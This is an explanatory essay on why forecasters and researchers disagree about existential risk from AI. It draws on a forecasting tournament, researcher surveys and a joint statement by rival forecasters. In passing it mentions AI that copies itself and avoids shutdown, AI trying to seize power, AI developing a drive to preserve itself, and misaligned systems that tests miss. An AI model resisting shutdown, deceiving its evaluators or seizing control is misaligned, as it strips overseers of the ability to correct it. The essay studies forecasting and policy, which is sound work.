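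The institute also asked the participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

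The figure is so low partly because the two groups were waiting for different evidence. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know how alignment research would turn out, while the sceptics wanted to see whether AI would produce lethal technologies or try to seize power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many of AI's abilities, though often debated, mattered little to either group.

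These forecasts are now more than three years old, and AI has advanced much faster than many forecasters expected. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that, according to a 2025 follow-up, superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament had given a probability of only 9.7% to AI benchmark results that later occurred. That is a large error, but it needn't change a sceptic's estimate of the risk if that estimate was never based on benchmark progress.

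A peer-reviewed version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), was published in *Risk Analysis*. The institute also set up a panel of experts who make repeated forecasts about AI. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will say in 2030 that AI has come closest to a scenario of rapid progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress and corrected the wording after critics objected. The question is about speed, so the answers don't show whether the experts who expect faster progress also see more danger.

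### How much of the gap is about dates?

Whether the 22 participants disagreed about timelines depends on the event. They gave almost the same probability that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. If a catastrophe requires such AI, its probability once the AI exists is about

0.20 / 0.88 = 23% for the concerned group, and
0.0012 / 0.90 = 0.13% for the sceptics.

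The gap is as wide as before. (The two groups could still have disagreed about whether such AI would arrive in 2035 or 2090, which "by 2100" would hide.)

They disagreed by 405 years about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. This matters a lot for the risk by 2100. Suppose the sceptics spread their first 50% evenly over the years from 2023 to 2450. The share that falls before 2100 is then

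0.5 × 77/427 = 0.09, or 9%.

Suppose also that the concerned group put 80% on displacement by 2100, and that a catastrophe requires displacement. The chance of catastrophe if displacement happens by 2100 is then 25% for the concerned group and 1.3% for the sceptics. The concerned group's estimate of the overall risk was 167 times the sceptics'. Allowing for the date of displacement cuts this to about 19 times, so the date explains much of the disagreement but far from all of it.

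But that date is a forecast about society as well as technology. The question asked when AI would dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other species in 2023. Someone might answer 2450 because they expect very capable AI to take centuries to develop, or because they expect people to have it by 2060 and keep it under control for nearly 400 years.

The agreement about the next thousand years is also less impressive than it looks, because that question covered more kinds of harm as well as more time. It included AI causing human extinction, misaligned AI halving the population, and AI making people so miserable that they rated their well-being below 4 out of 10. The question about 2100 counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Spread evenly over the thousand years, the sceptics' 30% would be about 3% per century, 25 times their estimate for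 existential catastrophe by 2100. Some of the agreement must therefore come from counting milder disasters or from expecting more danger in later centuries.

The narrow definition may also exaggerate the original gap. If AI took control permanently but left most people alive and prosperous, Carlsmith would probably call it an existential catastrophe, but it would fall outside the institute's definition. One reader of the results thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, but otherwise gave probabilities similar to the concerned group's. That reader's answer to the narrow question would make them look far less worried than they are.

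### Do people who expect AGI sooner see more risk?

Field surveyed a broader group by emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10% replied. The 111 respondents said how strongly they agreed with nine statements. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

Of these respondents, 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. They may have thought that today's AI could cause a catastrophe, or that researchers should take an interest in a risk without worrying about it.

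The statement about AGI being far away mixes a date with a judgement about priorities, so somebody who expects AGI in 2050 could agree or disagree with it. Field also asked when people *should* build AGI, not when they will. The answers correlated strongly with views about risk, but this shows only that people who consider AGI dangerous would rather wait for it.

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster see AI as a tool without goals of its own, which its users can always switch off, and tend to think others overstate the risk. People in the other expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Those who knew more about AI safety were less likely to see AI as a tool. For instance, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise AI more capable than people) thought we could always turn off badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

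Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Short readings about AI risk also changed respondents' views very little. The comparisons between professions are weak, because only about ten respondents worked on AI safety.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the largest survey, with responses in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those it reached. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that by 2027 machines without human help would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and a 50% chance by 2047. When the survey asked other respondents about automating every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so the 69-year difference suggests that wording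 strongly affects the answers.

Even for the question about tasks, people who named a year for each probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. A sceptic and a worrier could therefore appear to disagree by well over a decade only because they were asked in different ways.

The answers about risk were steadier. For one question, respondents assumed that machines would at some point outperform people at every task, and estimated how good or bad the long-run result would be. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. Three other questions, specifically about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, had medians of 5% or 10%. Limiting one of them to the next 100 years made only a modest difference. With the limit, 41% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, compared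 with 47% without it.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey after its 5% figure made headlines. Researchers who build AI aren't trained forecasters, and the 5% figure isn't a measurement. But the survey probably didn't attract only people with strong views, since just 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of machines smarter than people.

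Grace and colleagues don't report whether individual respondents who expected earlier dates saw more risk, but they give some indirect evidence. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% and the average fell from 14% to 9%, whereas one would expect these estimates to rise if earlier dates made people more worried. A comparison between regions suggests the opposite. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected such machines 11 years earlier than the rest, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 10%, twice the figure for those who had studied in Europe or North America. Many other things differ between regions and between years, so neither comparison is conclusive.

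AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, promised results from a 2024 survey. The more recent and direct evidence available comes from a much smaller group. In February 2026, the organisers of a conference on existential risk surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and their median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. People who expected AGI earlier tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. With only 59 people, the true correlation could be close to zero.

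The connection between timelines and risk estimates might be stronger in a group whose timelines varied more. Everyone at the conference gave a date for AGI between 2027 and 2045, so nobody could rate the risk as low on the grounds that AGI wouldn't arrive this century. Even with such similar dates, their estimates of the risk ranged from 5% to 95%.

Those who expected AGI by 2032 also leaned towards spending more of the field's resources on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

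### Two rival forecasts, eleven points of agreement

In November 2025, people on opposite sides of a well-known dispute about AI's future published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, and with Nicholas Carlini, who brought them together and wrote the first draft. At a two-day workshop that July, some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

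Their long-run forecasts do differ. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as top humans. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival, and the AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

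Even so, both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that the world would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. They thought existing benchmarks might be too easy for AI by 2027 or 2028, while AI might still fail to book flights reliably in 2029. They also expected AI to be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. This last prediction already looks doubtful, given what AI has since proved in mathematics.

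The two sides also agree on a good deal of policy. Both think that alignment remains unsolved and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss. They therefore say people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned and keep current systems from controlling nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. The statement supports independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Both sides also think it would be dangerous for a company to improve its AI very rapidly in secret.

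This dispute is more about dates than the one between the 22 forecasters, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI arrives within ten years. But their date depends on how they think AI develops. They think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because a system has to learn from the real world, which takes time. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, so METR's evidence from Anthropic should worry them more than a high benchmark score. Even if the two sides agreed on a date, they would still disagree about whether people could control strong AGI without aligning it.

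### Which explanation fits best?

Both groups expected human-level AI this century, so its date explains little of the 22 forecasters' disagreement. But the Forecasting Research Institute lists the date when AI far surpasses people as one of the four main sources of disagreement, along with how often AI will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

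The difficulty of alignment also explains part of the dispute. It was behind many of the concerned group's cruxes, and Field's clusters divide people partly by whether they expect AI to have goals of its own. But the joint statement shows that people can agree that alignment is unsolved and still disagree about the danger. They differ about whether society can manage AI that isn't fully aligned, so the most important factual question between them is how well society can adapt.

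The best explanation for why eight weeks of argument changed so little is that each side in effect put the burden of proof on the other. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and expected proof that AI would be an exception. They also doubted that long theoretical arguments are much use for forecasting. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight. They started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and expected proof that AI would be an exception.

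Groups that start this far apart can still disagree widely after seeing the same strong evidence. Suppose both see evidence that is 20 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Someone who starts at 20% should rise to 83%, but someone who starts at 0.12% should rise only to 2.3%. Both have responded correctly, but they are further apart in percentage points than before.

The two sides may still agree about what to do. Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought policymakers should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die in the same way as to a 25% chance. That view is much easier to defend for audits, emergency planning and research into the risk itself. It goes too far for an expensive policy such as a long ban, whose benefits depend on how large the risk is.
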